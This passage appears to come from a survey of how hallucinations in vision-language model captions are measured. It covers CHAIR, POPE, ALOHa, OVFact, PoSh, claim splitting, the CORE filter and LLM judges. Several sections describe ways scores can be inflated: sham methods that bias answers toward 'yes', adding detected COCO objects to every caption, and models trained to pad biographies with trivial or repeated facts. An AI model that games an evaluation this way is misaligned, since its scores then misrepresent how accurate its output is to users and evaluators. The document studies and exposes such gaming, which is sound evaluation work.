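Both passes used the same model, so they could share its mistakes. They agreed on 96% of the nouns that both marked as present or absent, but Wang and Lai left out 2,014 of the 9,403 image-and-noun pairs because at least one pass was inconclusive or classified the word as not naming an object. The wider vocabulary is still a list of single nouns, so the experiment doesn't measure errors in color, number or relations. On 100 images from another collection, MMBench, hallucinations fell from 77 to 3, again with a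 loss of 24% of real objects, so the result doesn't seem to depend on AMBER's images.

A smaller test with LLaVA-1.5-7B suggests that a stricter setting could be worse. On 100 AMBER images, CLOSE checked only the official list. Raising the share refused from 30% to 40% reduced listed hallucinations from 4 to 3, which a metric limited to the list would count as a slight improvement, but unlisted hallucinations rose from 25 to 33. The counts are small and come from a single judging pass, so chance may explain the difference.

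Blocked objects also return in forms that a word search doesn't recognize. Wang and Lai found misspellings such as "banannas", split words such as "hand bag", and vague substitutes such as "cellular device". Without a rule against switching languages, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote a blocked object in Chinese in 83 of its captions for AMBER's 1,004 images. CHAIR's script has no entry for "banannas", so an invented banana spelled that way wouldn't count as an error.

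To catch such words, Wang and Lai used their table of related words and banned non-English characters after the first refusal. On their development images, a refused object came back in 49 captions without the table and 5 with it. "Urinal" still occasionally returned as the French "urinoir". These fixes help a method that bans words, but an evaluator can't anticipate every spelling, so it is safer to check all the nouns in a sample of captions against the images.

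### Changing the balance of yes and no

POPE asks questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Because exactly half of the correct answers are "yes", accuracy is the average of two rates. Write A for the share of present objects that a model accepts and F for the share of absent objects that it wrongly accepts:

accuracy = (A + 1 − F) ÷ 2

share of "yes" answers = (A + F) ÷ 2

If a cautious model starts answering "yes" more often, both A and F rise. Accuracy improves as long as A rises more than F, even though the model now reports more objects that aren't there.

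Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found that this explained much of the success of a popular family of methods called contrastive decoding. One of these, VCD, runs the model on the real image and on a distorted copy, then adjusts the score of each possible next word:

new score = score with real image + α × (score with real image − score with distorted image)

The distorted image is supposed to make the model hallucinate, so that subtracting the resulting scores removes the hallucinations. Yin and colleagues found that it mostly made LLaVA-1.5-7B answer "no", so subtracting those scores pushes the model toward "yes".

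They also built two sham methods that could not improve the model's vision. One added the instruction "Answer Yes if possible" to the question. The other changed the answer to "yes" whenever the model gave "yes" and "no" similar probabilities. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the random version of POPE. The last two columns are calculated from the first two with the formulas above.

| Method | "Yes" answers | Accuracy | Present objects accepted | Absent objects accepted |
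|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.2% | 87.1% | 76.3% | 2.1% |
| VCD | 46.4% | 88.6% | 85.0% | 7.8% |
| SID, a related method | 42.4% | 87.9% | 80.3% | 4.5% |
| Sham: added instruction | 40.2% | 87.6% | 77.8% | 2.6% |
| Sham: close calls become "yes" | 44.2% | 89.6% | 83.8% | 4.6% |

VCD raised accuracy by 1.5 points, but the model accepted nearly four times as many absent objects as before. Those acceptances are the hallucinations the method is supposed to prevent. The second sham method raised accuracy more than VCD did.

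The gains disappeared when the model already answered "yes" often enough. On the adversarial version of a test built from GQA, another image collection, the original model answered "yes" 54.0% of the time. VCD raised this to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. Neuhaus and Hein showed that many of POPE's original "yes" labels are wrong, which may also have helped methods that answer "yes" more often.

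Yin and colleagues identified another source of apparent progress. A model can either always give its most probable answer, which is called greedy decoding, or choose at random according to the probabilities. In one example, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave the correct answer, "no", a probability of 91.2%, so random choice would produce a wrong "yes" 8.8% of the time. Contrastive methods include a rule that removes unlikely words, so in cases like this only "no" remains. The rule makes random choice behave like greedy decoding, but it has nothing to do with hallucination.

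The rule alone raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on the random version of the GQA questions by 1.6 points, compared with 2.8 for VCD. On the other two versions, the rule raised accuracy by 1.3 and 1.2 points, compared with 1.4 and 1.3 for VCD. The rule therefore explains just over half of VCD's gain on the random version and nearly all of it on the other two.

Free descriptions did not improve either. With greedy decoding, VCD increased CHAIRs from 21.6% to 25.4%, and SID increased it to 24.9%. This is strong evidence that neither method is a general remedy for hallucination, at least in the models tested. But CLOSE, which also acts during decoding, removed hallucinations that a judge had confirmed by looking at the images, so these results don't rule out every change to decoding.

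A POPE result would expose most of these problems if it also included the error rate on absent objects, reported separately from accuracy, and a comparison with greedy decoding. Yin and colleagues also recommend reporting how many correct answers a method changes to wrong ones.

### Asking about every object

Even when a method doesn't change the balance of answers, POPE's choice of questions affects the score. Kaul and colleagues calculated that POPE's three versions together cover at most 12 of COCO's 80 objects per image. They built POPE-Complete, which covers all 80 objects for each of 5,000 images, a total of 400,000 questions.

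| Model | POPE precision | POPE F1 | POPE-Complete precision | POPE-Complete F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.3 | 58.0% | 73.0% | 7.7% | 14.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 81.9% | 86.1% | 58.7% | 69.7% |

Precision here is the share of "yes" answers that are correct. A precision of 7.7% means about 12 wrong "yes" answers for each correct one.

Most objects on the list are absent from any given image, which explains much of the drop. Suppose an image contains 3 of the 80 objects, and in both tests a model says "yes" to 90% of the present objects and 5% of the absent ones. When asked about the 3 present objects and 3 absent ones, it gives an average of 2.7 correct "yes" answers and 0.15 wrong ones, a precision of 95%. When asked about all 80, it gives an average of 2.7 correct and 3.85 wrong, a precision of 41%.

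Kaul and colleagues conclude that POPE severely underestimates hallucination. This is true of the total number of false objects a model would accept if asked about every object. For a user who asks about one object, the error rate per question matters more, and the balanced test can estimate that rate if its absent objects are typical of those people ask about.

Neither version is a good guide to what a model invents in its own descriptions. Kaul and colleagues ranked 11 models on POPE and on THRONE, their test of free descriptions. The rank correlation was only 0.2, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. For POPE-Complete it was 0.4. These figures are imprecise because they rest on only 11 models. An approximate 95% interval for the first runs from −0.5 to 0.7, so the true correlation could be negative or fairly strongly positive. The models date from 2024 or earlier,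 and newer ones might behave differently.

Results on the two kinds of test can differ widely. Between LLaVA-1.3 and LLaVA-1.5, F1 on POPE rose from 73.0% to 86.1%, but precision on THRONE fell from 79.9% to 69.9%. CLOSE greatly reduced hallucination in captions, but Wang and Lai found that it changed none of the 8,910 POPE answers they checked. CLOSE has nothing to act on in these answers because a reply of "yes" or "no" doesn't name an object.

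### Side effects, tuning and deliberate gaming

The sham methods were deliberate demonstrations. In the other cases, researchers wanted to reduce hallucinations, and the changes that improved a score also had effects the score didn't measure. This can happen even if no one trains a model on the score, because developers use the score, or the labels behind it, in several other ways.

The mildest way a score can improve while errors remain is through the choice of settings. Zhong and colleagues searched for the settings at which each method performed best. For AdaIAT, they tried six values of the threshold that controls when it intervenes, and chose the one with the lowest CHAIRs, 31.4%. The highest was 34.4%. On 500 captions, differences of this size can easily be due to chance, so the best of several results is likely to overstate the method's performance slightly. Choosing the settings on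 one set of images and reporting the score on another avoids this.

Some methods use the labels more directly. Zhong and colleagues used COCO's labels to identify 22,015 real and 9,473 hallucinated object words, then compared the two groups to work out how strongly AdaIAT should intervene. OSGA, another method Wang and Lai describe, makes a fixed adjustment to a model's internal activity. Its developers fitted that adjustment to a single example they had selected with CHAIR.

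Kaul and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 to list which COCO objects were present or absent before answering. Its average precision on THRONE rose from 69.9% to 87.2%, and coverage rose from 56.4% to 76.6%. Because coverage also rose, the model wasn't just saying less. But the training and the test used the same 80 categories, so the result can't show whether the model also invents fewer objects outside them, such as hats.

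A test without a fixed list gives some idea of how well such gains carry over. Zhong and colleagues tested four methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B with CHAIR and OpenCHAIR. IAT is a simpler version of AdaIAT.

| Method | CHAIRi | Change | OpenCHAIR | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.3% | | 29.2% | |
| PAI | 7.8% | −41% | 26.6% | −9% |
| HGAI | 6.9% | −48% | 26.1% | −11% |
| IAT | 9.0% | −32% | 25.4% | −13% |
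| AdaIAT | 8.3% | −38% | 25.2% | −14% |

All four methods reduced both scores, so the gains extended beyond CHAIR's 80 objects. The percentage reductions were much smaller on OpenCHAIR, though. OpenCHAIR's false alarms, which a model can't remove by hallucinating less, may explain part of the difference. The ranking also changed. PAI and HGAI had the lowest CHAIRi scores of the four methods but the highest OpenCHAIR scores.

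A model that writes "A natural scene" gets low coverage and F1 scores, but a developer who set out to game the metrics could run a separate program that recognizes COCO's 80 objects and add the ones it detects with the highest confidence to every caption. Precision, coverage and F1 could then all be high, and word variety and length could look normal, even if the rest of the caption contained any number of wrong colors, actions and unlisted objects.

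Evaluators can make this harder by choosing the objects to check after the developer submits the model, or by keeping the list secret. A secret list still has gaps, so evaluators would also need to check some captions in full.

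## Extracting objects, claims and relations without a fixed list

A metric can work without a fixed list if a language model or a grammar parser extracts whatever objects, relations or whole claims the text contains. If the text says that a bareheaded man is wearing a hat, the metric can then count the hat as an error. It still needs something to check the hat against, and its score now also depends on how the model or parser divides the text.

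### How ALOHa matches objects

ALOHa, the metric that Petryk and colleagues built as an alternative to CHAIR, works in five steps:

1. GPT-3.5 lists the visible objects in the caption, including their adjectives, and does the same for captions that people wrote for the image. An object detector trained on COCO adds the objects it finds in the image.
2. The program adjusts the lists. If people wrote "white shirt", it also adds "shirt", so that a less specific caption loses nothing. It drops objects that the caption calls only possible, and for "a fork or a knife" it keeps whichever matches better.
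3. A text-embedding model turns each name into a list of numbers, so that the program can score how similar two names are in meaning, from 0 to 1.
4. The Hungarian method, a standard algorithm for assignment problems, pairs each object in the caption with a different reference object so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
5. Each object's score is its similarity to its partner, and the lowest of these becomes the caption's score.

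Suppose a photograph shows a man with an acoustic guitar beside a stool, and the human captions mention a man, a guitar and a stool. A model generates the caption "A man plays an electric guitar next to a banjo." The similarities below are invented.

| In the caption | man | guitar | stool |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| electric guitar | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| banjo | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

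The best of the six possible assignments matches man with man, electric guitar with guitar, and banjo with stool, for a total of 1.9. Matching banjo with guitar would leave stool for electric guitar and lower the total to 1.8. The banjo therefore scores 0.1, and so does the caption. If banjo and electric guitar could both match guitar, the banjo would score 0.6.

The electric guitar is also an error, but it scores 0.8. If the caption left out the banjo, its lowest score would be 0.8 and it would look nearly correct. Petryk and colleagues show this problem in a real caption, where "electric guitar" scored high although the guitar in the photograph was acoustic. ALOHa gave low scores to the caption's other three invented objects, while CHAIR found only one of them, a chair.

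No score cutoff reliably separates correct phrases from wrong ones. In two of the paper's examples, "tall building" scored 0.59, but it was correct for one image and wrong for the other, which showed a single-story building. A correct "cloudy sky" scored only 0.45 because the human captions didn't mention it, while a wrong "round wooden table" scored 0.74 because GPT-3.5 had mistakenly added a dining table to the reference objects.

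Only about 135 of the 400 test captions in HAT, the expert-labeled set, contain an error. ALOHa located the error in about 27 of them (20.3%), and CHAIR in about 9 (6.7%). When Petryk and colleagues replaced ALOHa's similarity scores with exact word matching, it still located about 25 (18.7%). Nearly all of ALOHa's advantage over CHAIR on this test therefore comes from extracting objects without a list, and the sample is too small to show whether the similarity scores help at all.

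### Checking objects without human captions

The one-to-one matching depends on a complete set of references. If the references in the example above had left out the stool, the banjo would have no match. Wysoczańska, Buch and colleagues (2025) point out in *OVFact* that ALOHa ignores unmatched objects, so the caption's score would rise from 0.1 to 0.8.

OpenCHAIR avoids the need to describe existing photographs, because its images were generated from the captions that serve as its reference. Ben-Kish and colleagues removed the 3% of pairs in which the image didn't fit or was of poor quality. To score a model's caption, a parser picks out the objects, and a language model answers whether an image with the original caption would contain each one:

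OpenCHAIR = objects judged absent ÷ all objects checked

In an example from Ben-Kish and colleagues, a model describes an image of a child playing the drums as "A man playing the guitar". CHAIR finds no error, because "man" and "child" share a category and guitars aren't on its list, while OpenCHAIR counts two errors. OpenCHAIR's object-by-object decisions were also more accurate than CHAIR's in the manual check described earlier. But it can only test models on its own generated images. Wysoczańska and colleagues also note that its short captions typically describe a single object, so a long, accurate description would cause many false alarms.

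OVFact needs no human references, so it can score a caption of any image. A language model extracts the objects with their adjectives, and two image-recognition tools look for each one. The first tool draws boxes around objects. The second marks regions and is better at finding things like water, sky and concrete. If either tool finds the object, it counts as real:

precision = objects found in the image ÷ objects extracted from the caption

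To measure coverage, OVFact collects reference objects, finds each one's highest similarity to anything in the caption, and averages these scores. The reference objects come from human captions where reliable ones exist. Otherwise, the tools search the image for 2,792 concepts taken from existing datasets. Coverage then depends on a closed vocabulary, even though precision is still measured with an open one.

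On DOCCI, a collection of photographs with long human descriptions, OVFact's precision score agreed with human judgments 72.1% of the time, compared with 48.6% for ALOHa, which was given the human captions. OVFact's coverage score agreed 80.7% of the time.

But the tools miss many real objects. Wysoczańska and colleagues marked the objects in 100 human-written descriptions from each of two collections. The language model extracted 97% of them, but the tools found only 72% in the DOCCI images and 79% in the other collection. A caption with no mistakes would therefore get a precision of about 72% to 79%.

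This also shrinks the differences between models. Let *a* be the share of real objects that the tools find, *b* the share of invented objects that they wrongly find, and *h* the true hallucination rate. Then:

measured precision = a × (1 − h) + b × h

The study gives *a* but not *b*. If *a* is 72% and *b* is 20%, a model that hallucinates 10% of its objects gets a precision of 66.8%, which looks like an error rate of 33%. If the model's hallucination rate falls to 5%, its measured precision rises only to 69.4%. The score ranks the two versions correctly but poorly estimates how often either one is wrong. It could also misrank two models if one mentions more small or partly hidden objects, which the tools often miss.

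### Scene graphs

To check colors and positions, a program has to track which detail belongs to which object. A scene graph does this by storing a description as objects, their attributes and the relations between them. "A red cup on a blue table" becomes the objects *cup* and *table*, the attributes *cup: red* and *table: blue*, and the relation *cup, on, table*.

SPICE, a 2016 caption score and one of CHAIR's predecessors, uses a grammar-based parser to turn the model's caption and the human captions into such graphs, then measures how well their parts match. CAPTURE is a later metric for detailed descriptions. *SC-Captioner* (2025) notes that CAPTURE compares all the attributes in two descriptions regardless of which objects they belong to. If a caption swaps the colors of the cup and the table, "red" and "blue" still match.

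Ananthram, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025), in *PoSh*, make the same criticism of both SPICE and CAPTURE. In their example, a painting shows a man on the right pouring water and another figure standing in the center. One description gets this right, while another says the man in the center is pouring the water and wrongly calls all three figures nude. Both metrics scored the worse description higher.

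Their own metric, PoSh, uses the graph as a list of questions:

1. A grammar parser builds a graph from each sentence of the model's description and of an expert's reference description. A second program works out which phrases refer to the same object and joins the graphs.
2. PoSh finds a phrase that identifies each object, such as "woman in white", so that it doesn't confuse two women.
3. A language model with 14 billion parameters rates from 1 to 5 how well the reference supports each part of the model's graph. Low ratings indicate mistakes.
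4. It does the same in the other direction to find details of the reference that the model left out.
5. PoSh averages the ratings into one score for mistakes and one for omissions.

Ananthram and colleagues tested this on works from the US National Gallery of Art, whose accessibility descriptions average 251 words. Art history students compared pairs of model-written descriptions. The table shows the rank correlation between their preferences and the difference in each metric's scores, where 1 is perfect agreement. DCScore uses GPT-4o to extract and check small factual statements.

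| Metric | Mistakes | Omissions | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPICE | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| CAPTURE | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| DCScore | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| PoSh | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

PoSh and DCScore are about equally good at judging mistakes, and PoSh is clearly better at judging omissions. Finding the exact words that are wrong is much harder. Even with the best possible cutoff, PoSh's F1 on that task was 0.58, against 0.50 for random guessing. Its score can help a researcher choose between two descriptions, but it isn't reliable enough to highlight the errors in either one.

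*Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) instead counts the edits needed to turn the model's graph into the correct one. If every edit has the same weight, inventing a dog and failing to mention one add equally to the total, so the score can't distinguish a model that invents too much from one that says too little.

### Separate scores for faithfulness and coverage

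VALOR-Eval, developed by Qiu and colleagues, keeps these two problems apart. GPT-4 first extracts features from a description, such as objects, colored objects or positions. It then matches them by meaning with features that people annotated, so "plaid shirt" matches "checkered shirt". It puts vaguer descriptions in a separate group. "Red clothes" is true of a red dress but less specific. The two scores treat this group differently:

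faithfulness = (exact matches + vaguer matches) ÷ features in the description

coverage = exact matches ÷ annotated features

Suppose people annotated four features, including a red dress and a blue car, and the model's output includes red clothes, a blue car and a green hat that doesn't exist. Faithfulness is 2/3, or 67%, and coverage is 1/4, or 25%. Vague wording such as "red clothes" doesn't lower faithfulness, but it doesn't count toward coverage.

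Qiu and colleagues tested ten models from 2024 or earlier on 211 images. Emu2 had the highest average faithfulness (75.0%) and the lowest coverage (8.1%), while GPT-4V had the highest coverage (28.0%) but only 54.6% faithfulness. A hallucination score alone would put Emu2 far ahead of GPT-4V. GPT-4V's low faithfulness may be partly a measurement error, because a more detailed description will include more true details that the annotators left out.

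The scores correlated closely with human evaluation for one model's descriptions, at 0.89 or higher for objects, colors, counts and sizes. The correlations for positions were lower, at 0.78 for faithfulness and 0.86 for coverage. Qiu and colleagues also compared their method with CHAIR on 20 newly annotated COCO images. After subtracting false alarms, their method detected 82% to 90% of the hallucinated objects, depending on the model, and CHAIR detected 6% to 30%. These percentages could come from as few as 9 to 17 hallucinated objects per model.

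### Splitting text into atomic claims

Scene graphs suit images, but many statements don't fit neatly into objects, attributes and relations. The alternative is to split a text into atomic claims, short statements of one fact each. FActScore, introduced in 2023, made this approach popular for biographies written by language models. One language model splits the biography, and a second checks each claim against Wikipedia:

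FActScore = supported claims ÷ all claims

FaithScore applies the idea to descriptions of images. According to Qiu and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks, it evaluates objects, attributes and relations without human annotation, but doesn't measure coverage.

Here is how the method would handle the caption "A man in a red hat sits on a bench beside a sleeping dog" for a photograph of a bareheaded man on a bench beside a dog that is awake.

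| Atomic claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| There is a man. | true |
| The man is wearing a hat. | false |
| The hat is red. | false |
| The man is sitting on a bench. | true |
| There is a dog beside the bench. | true |
| The dog is asleep. | false |

Half of the claims are true, so the score is 50%. CHAIR would find a person, a bench and a dog and report no errors.

The invented hat counts twice, because a hat that doesn't exist can't be red. If the program had written "The man is wearing a red hat" as one claim, the score would be 3/5, or 60%. Systems divide text differently. *A Glance Is All You Need* (2026) tells its model to split "He is tall, thin, and pale" into three claims. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators got a different number of claims from 66 of 277 sentences, and ChatGPT usually produced more. Metropolitansky and Larson argue in *Towards Effective Extraction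 and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) that splitting has no natural endpoint. A sentence about California banning plastic bags also implies that at least one state has a ban and that California exists.

Some metrics explicitly weight claims by importance. *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026) splits the human caption into a checklist and gives visual details such as colors and counts a weight of 2, relations 1.5 and objects 1. These weights suit a test of whether a model notices details, but a developer could raise the score by adding colors while leaving out objects.

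The verifier can also report how sure it is. *VisExMEM* (2026) locates the part of the image that each claim is about, then has a model judge the claim from that region and the whole image. It takes the model's log-probabilities for "yes" and "no" and converts the difference into a score between 0 and 1:

claim score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(yes − no)))

A difference of 2 in favor of "yes" gives 0.88, a difference of 2 in favor of "no" gives 0.12, and a tie gives 0.5. The caption's score is the average over all claims. A caption of uncertain claims can therefore score the same as one with half its claims clearly true and half clearly false.

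### Dropped and distorted claims

Current language models rarely distort simple text when they split it into claims. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers checked 410 claims from 15 responses by hand. One claim misstated the response, 13 made no sense without the surrounding text, and 3 claims were missing.

Harder text causes more extraction problems. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) compares three methods on biographies and on LongFact, a set of long answers about subjects such as business and virology. RefChecker writes each claim as a subject, a relation and an object, while VeriScore writes full sentences. The paper's own method, also called TriQua, adds labeled details such as a date or place to the subject, relation and object. The table shows the share of claims that a language model judged to keep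 the meaning of the source and the share it judged understandable alone.

| Method | Meaning kept, biographies | Meaning kept, LongFact | Understandable alone, biographies | Understandable alone, LongFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 99.5% | 92.9% | 98.4% | 91.3% |
| VeriScore | 99.6% | 97.0% | 99.2% | 98.0% |
| TriQua | 99.6% | 98.5% | 97.8% | 95.4% |

A second model was slightly stricter in most cases but ranked the methods the same way on LongFact. The researchers treat these figures as comparisons rather than exact error rates because no person checked them.

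On LongFact, TriQua extracted about 50 claims per answer, so even the best distortion rate, 1.5%, means about three distorted claims in every four answers. This matters little if a fifth of a model's claims are false, but if only 2% are false, the splitting step distorts nearly as many claims as the model gets wrong.

Some distortions come from the extraction instructions. Suppose a caption describes a dog biting "something, possibly a Frisbee". ALOHa ignores the Frisbee because the caption marks it as uncertain. *IntroConformal* (2026) instructs the model to remove such hedges, which leaves the claim that there is a Frisbee. If there isn't one, the phrase counts as an error under IntroConformal but not under ALOHa.

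The papers also treat opinions differently. *IntroConformal* leaves out phrases such as "a majestic sight" because nobody can verify them from the image. *BalCapRL* (2026) extracts subjective statements too, but accepts a claim only if it is true and a person could point to the thing in the image. A flowery description would therefore lose points under *BalCapRL* but not under *IntroConformal*.

### Lost context

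A claim can repeat the words of a text but change their meaning by leaving out a qualifier. Liu and colleagues use the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." A splitter may reduce this to "France has a population of 64.5 million". A verifier that finds a figure including the overseas departments will then reject the claim, although the original sentence was correct.

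In medical advice, a missing condition can be dangerous. *MedScore* (2025) lists omitted conditions among the common faults of claim splitting. For example, if a chatbot writes "You can take ibuprofen unless you have a stomach ulcer" and the extracted claim is only "You can take ibuprofen", the claim is wrong for patients with a stomach ulcer.

Lost context can also hide errors. The description with the wrong man pouring water could be split into "There is a man in the center" and "A man is pouring water". Both claims are true of the painting, so checking them separately would miss the mistake.

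Adding context back can create new problems. VeriScore's claims were the easiest to understand alone, but Liu and colleagues found that it sometimes added information that wasn't in the source. And when one long claim keeps every detail, a wrong year makes the whole claim false. TriQua therefore scores the main statement and each added detail separately. For the sentence about France, it would count the population, the date and the exclusion of overseas departments as three units, so a wrong date would lose only one third of the credit.

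On 157 biographies by ChatGPT, this reduced the average difference between automatic and human scores from 9.2 to 8.2 percentage points, compared with scoring each long claim as a whole. The remaining difference is large enough to reverse the order of two similar biographies. The human scores aren't fully independent, because the annotators worked from claims that a language model had split.

Metropolitansky and Larson suggest ignoring missing context unless it changes the verdict. They have a model write a version of each claim with as much context as possible, look for evidence for both versions, and compare the results. In one example, a podcast guest, John Smith, supports government regulations in a discussion about electric vehicles. The short claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a fact-checker might reject it after finding that he opposes regulating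 AI. In another example, "the court" can only mean the US Supreme Court, so leaving out its name doesn't change the verdict.

### When checking the whole statement works better

Splitting a short statement into smaller claims doesn't reliably help a verifier decide whether it is true. Hu, Long and Wang note in *Decomposition Dilemmas* (2024) that earlier studies found both gains and losses. *MiniCheck* (2024) found almost no change for GPT-4 and mixed results for smaller fact-checkers, at two to four times the cost.

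Newer models show the same pattern. Liu and colleagues gave their verifiers short claims together with the relevant evidence. With the larger of two Qwen3.5 models, checking each claim whole gave an F1 of 86.2%, and splitting it with TriQua gave 85.9%. With the smaller model, checking claims whole gave 87.6% and splitting them gave 83.5%.

The main reason is that one rejected part makes the whole claim count as unsupported. If a verifier accepts 97% of true parts and its mistakes are independent, it accepts a true claim with four parts only 0.97⁴, or about 89%, of the time. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting claims improved results only when each part came with its own matching evidence, and could make them worse when every part came with the same evidence for the whole claim.

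Checking a complex statement without splitting it can also cause errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that a model sometimes accepted such a statement because the evidence supported part of it. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) splits a claim to find evidence, then judges that evidence against the full claim.

These results concern a single verdict on a short statement. A long image description needs a score for how much of it is wrong, which a single verdict can't provide. A practical compromise is to split the description into claims but show the verifier each claim with the complete sentence it came from.

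### True details that the check rejects

Reference labels can still be incomplete with an open vocabulary. PoSh compares two texts without using the image, so if a model correctly describes a ring that the museum's expert didn't mention, PoSh counts the ring as a mistake. *SC-Captioner* tries to fill such gaps by having GPT-4o list attributes for every object in the image. This should reduce false alarms, but if GPT-4o lists a wrong color, the metric will accept the same mistake from the model being tested.

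Checking claims directly against the image avoids the problem of incomplete references but depends on what the verifier can detect. OVFact's tools miss more than a fifth of real objects, and a vision-language model may make errors similar to those of the model it grades. Ananthram and colleagues based PoSh on human references partly because such shared errors could harm blind users who depend on the descriptions. But PoSh also makes errors. Its language model had an F1 of 0.85 against human judgments when deciding whether a text supports a detail, and its extraction step had an F1 of 0.89.

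### Padding with easy claims

Any score that measures the share of true claims rises when a model adds true claims, however trivial. The caption about the man in the red hat has three true claims out of six. If the model adds six empty statements, such as "The dog is an animal" and "The man is a person", the score rises to 9/12, or 75%. If it adds 24, the score reaches 90%, even though the caption still mentions the hat.

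In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this on biographies. They trained Mistral 7B and the much older GPT-2 to write in two bad styles. One stated only things that are obviously true of almost anyone, and the other repeated easy facts in different words. For a footballer, the repetitive style might say that he plays professionally, belongs to a squad and plays in a league.

They also developed a filter, CORE, that removes such claims before verification. It works in three steps:

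1. A person or a language model writes a list of claims that are true of nearly every subject, such as "X is a person" and "X breathes".
2. A second model estimates how likely each claim in the text is, given that list. The claim's weight is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a certain claim gets 0 and a claim with a probability of 1% gets 4.6.
3. The program picks the set of claims with the highest total weight, but it can't pick two claims if one implies the other.

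For example, if a text yields both "Michael Collins was a pilot" and "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for the Apollo 11 mission", CORE keeps only the second. It also drops most claims that don't follow from the source text. The final score is the share of the selected claims that the verifier supports.

| Biographies by | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, normal style | 54.0% | 49.6% |
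| Mistral, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Without the filter, GPT-2 scored 28 points higher than a far more capable model with output that contained almost no information. Repetition worked less well for GPT-2, probably because a model must produce at least one correct fact about a person before it can repeat it. With CORE, the normal biographies had the highest score.

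Padding can also hide new errors. Jiang and colleagues took ordinary biographies, changed about half of the supported facts into false ones, and added sentences in the two bad styles. With enough padding, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals on FActScore, but they never did with CORE.

The filter also guards against listing every possibility. If a model doesn't know how a coin landed, it can claim both heads and tails, and one of the two claims will be true. CORE's weights favor the combined claim that the coin landed on both, which is false, so the model gets no credit.

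CORE changes the scores of honest text too. Under a related metric, Mistral's normal score on medical questions fell from 83.4% to 71.3%. CORE detects a trivial claim only if the claim follows from the prepared list, so a developer could look for easy facts that the list doesn't cover. Jiang and colleagues tested it on written text, and a version for captions would need its own list of things that are true of most images.

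Removing duplicate claims makes little difference to the score when nobody is trying to inflate it. In *DnDScore* (2024), filtering claims with CORE changed FActScore by less than two points for every method of splitting the text except one, where the change was almost four points. The quality of the filter matters more when text is deliberately padded. *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* treats claims in its checklist as duplicates only if they are identical apart from capital letters and spacing. A filter that simple would remove a second "There is a dog" from a padded caption but not "A dog is present".

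How much padding can raise a score also depends on how the metric combines its results. ALOHa uses the lowest similarity, so adding correct objects can't make up for an invented banjo. But a longer description is more likely to include a bad match, as with CHAIRs. Both ALOHa and VALOR-Eval also accept vague wording, such as "clothes" for a red dress. VALOR-Eval's coverage score exposes this, but ALOHa has no equivalent.

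Measuring coverage makes padding less rewarding, since trivial claims don't match anything in a detailed reference. But it can lead a model to say too much. Ananthram and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to raise its PoSh score and compared it with a version trained to imitate the museum's descriptions. Graduate students judged 40 pairs on a scale from −2 to 2, with positive numbers favoring the PoSh-trained model. The PoSh-trained model did better on omissions (0.43) and slightly better overall (0.14), but worse on mistakes (−0.24).

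## Language models as judges

An evaluator can also give a whole description to a language model, called an LLM judge, and ask whether the description is correct. The judge can detect an invented hat, a wrong color or a misread sign without a label for any of them. It is also cheap. The automatic test of image descriptions in *CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) costs about $4 per model. But the score depends on how accurately the judge reads the image and which kinds of answer it tends to score higher.

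### Ways to set up a judge

A judge can grade one text at a time or compare two. Saito and colleagues show the judge an image with a single sentence and ask for a score from 0 to 100. Cheng and colleagues show it an image with two descriptions and ask which is better, with ties allowed. They had first asked people to rate single descriptions from 1 to 5, but most descriptions covered the main content of the image, and the annotators' grades were inconsistent. Comparisons are easier to make but give only a relative result, so a caption can win even if both captions wrongly say that the bareheaded man is wearing a hat.

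Some judges also receive a reference, such as a correct answer or a description written by a person. Without one, a judge has to rely on what it learned in training or on its own interpretation of the image. Judges that don't receive the image, such as the language models that score radiology reports, can only compare one text with another.

A judge's instructions can invite open criticism or provide a rubric, which is a list of things to check. Their wording can also affect how well the judge does. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve judges with three versions of the prompt, using pairs of chatbot answers in seven languages and five criteria, including truthfulness and safety. The same judge came first with all three versions in only 4 of the 35 combinations of language and criterion.

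### When a rubric becomes a fixed list

A rubric makes verdicts easier to compare, but a rubric with fixed error categories is another closed list of labels. If it covers only objects, colors and counts, a judge that follows it has no category for an error such as confusing a man leading a horse with a man riding one.

In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable chatbot behavior, the judge receives a response with one named violation and decides whether the response is an example of it. The judge agreed with individual annotators 86.7% of the time, and two annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. But the annotators answered the same narrow question, so even good agreement can't show whether the rubric is missing a violation.

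Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, used five categories for errors about images: inventions, wrong descriptions of real things, misread text, wrong counts and "other". They had Gemma 3, a vision-language model, sort thousands of outputs before people annotated a selection. It assigned outputs to misread text and wrong counts much less often than to the first two categories. These errors may be rarer, as they were in Wada and colleagues' annotations, or the judge may miss them. To get a more balanced selection, Mickus and colleagues included every output the judge had placed in the two rare categories, but this could not recover cases it had missed.

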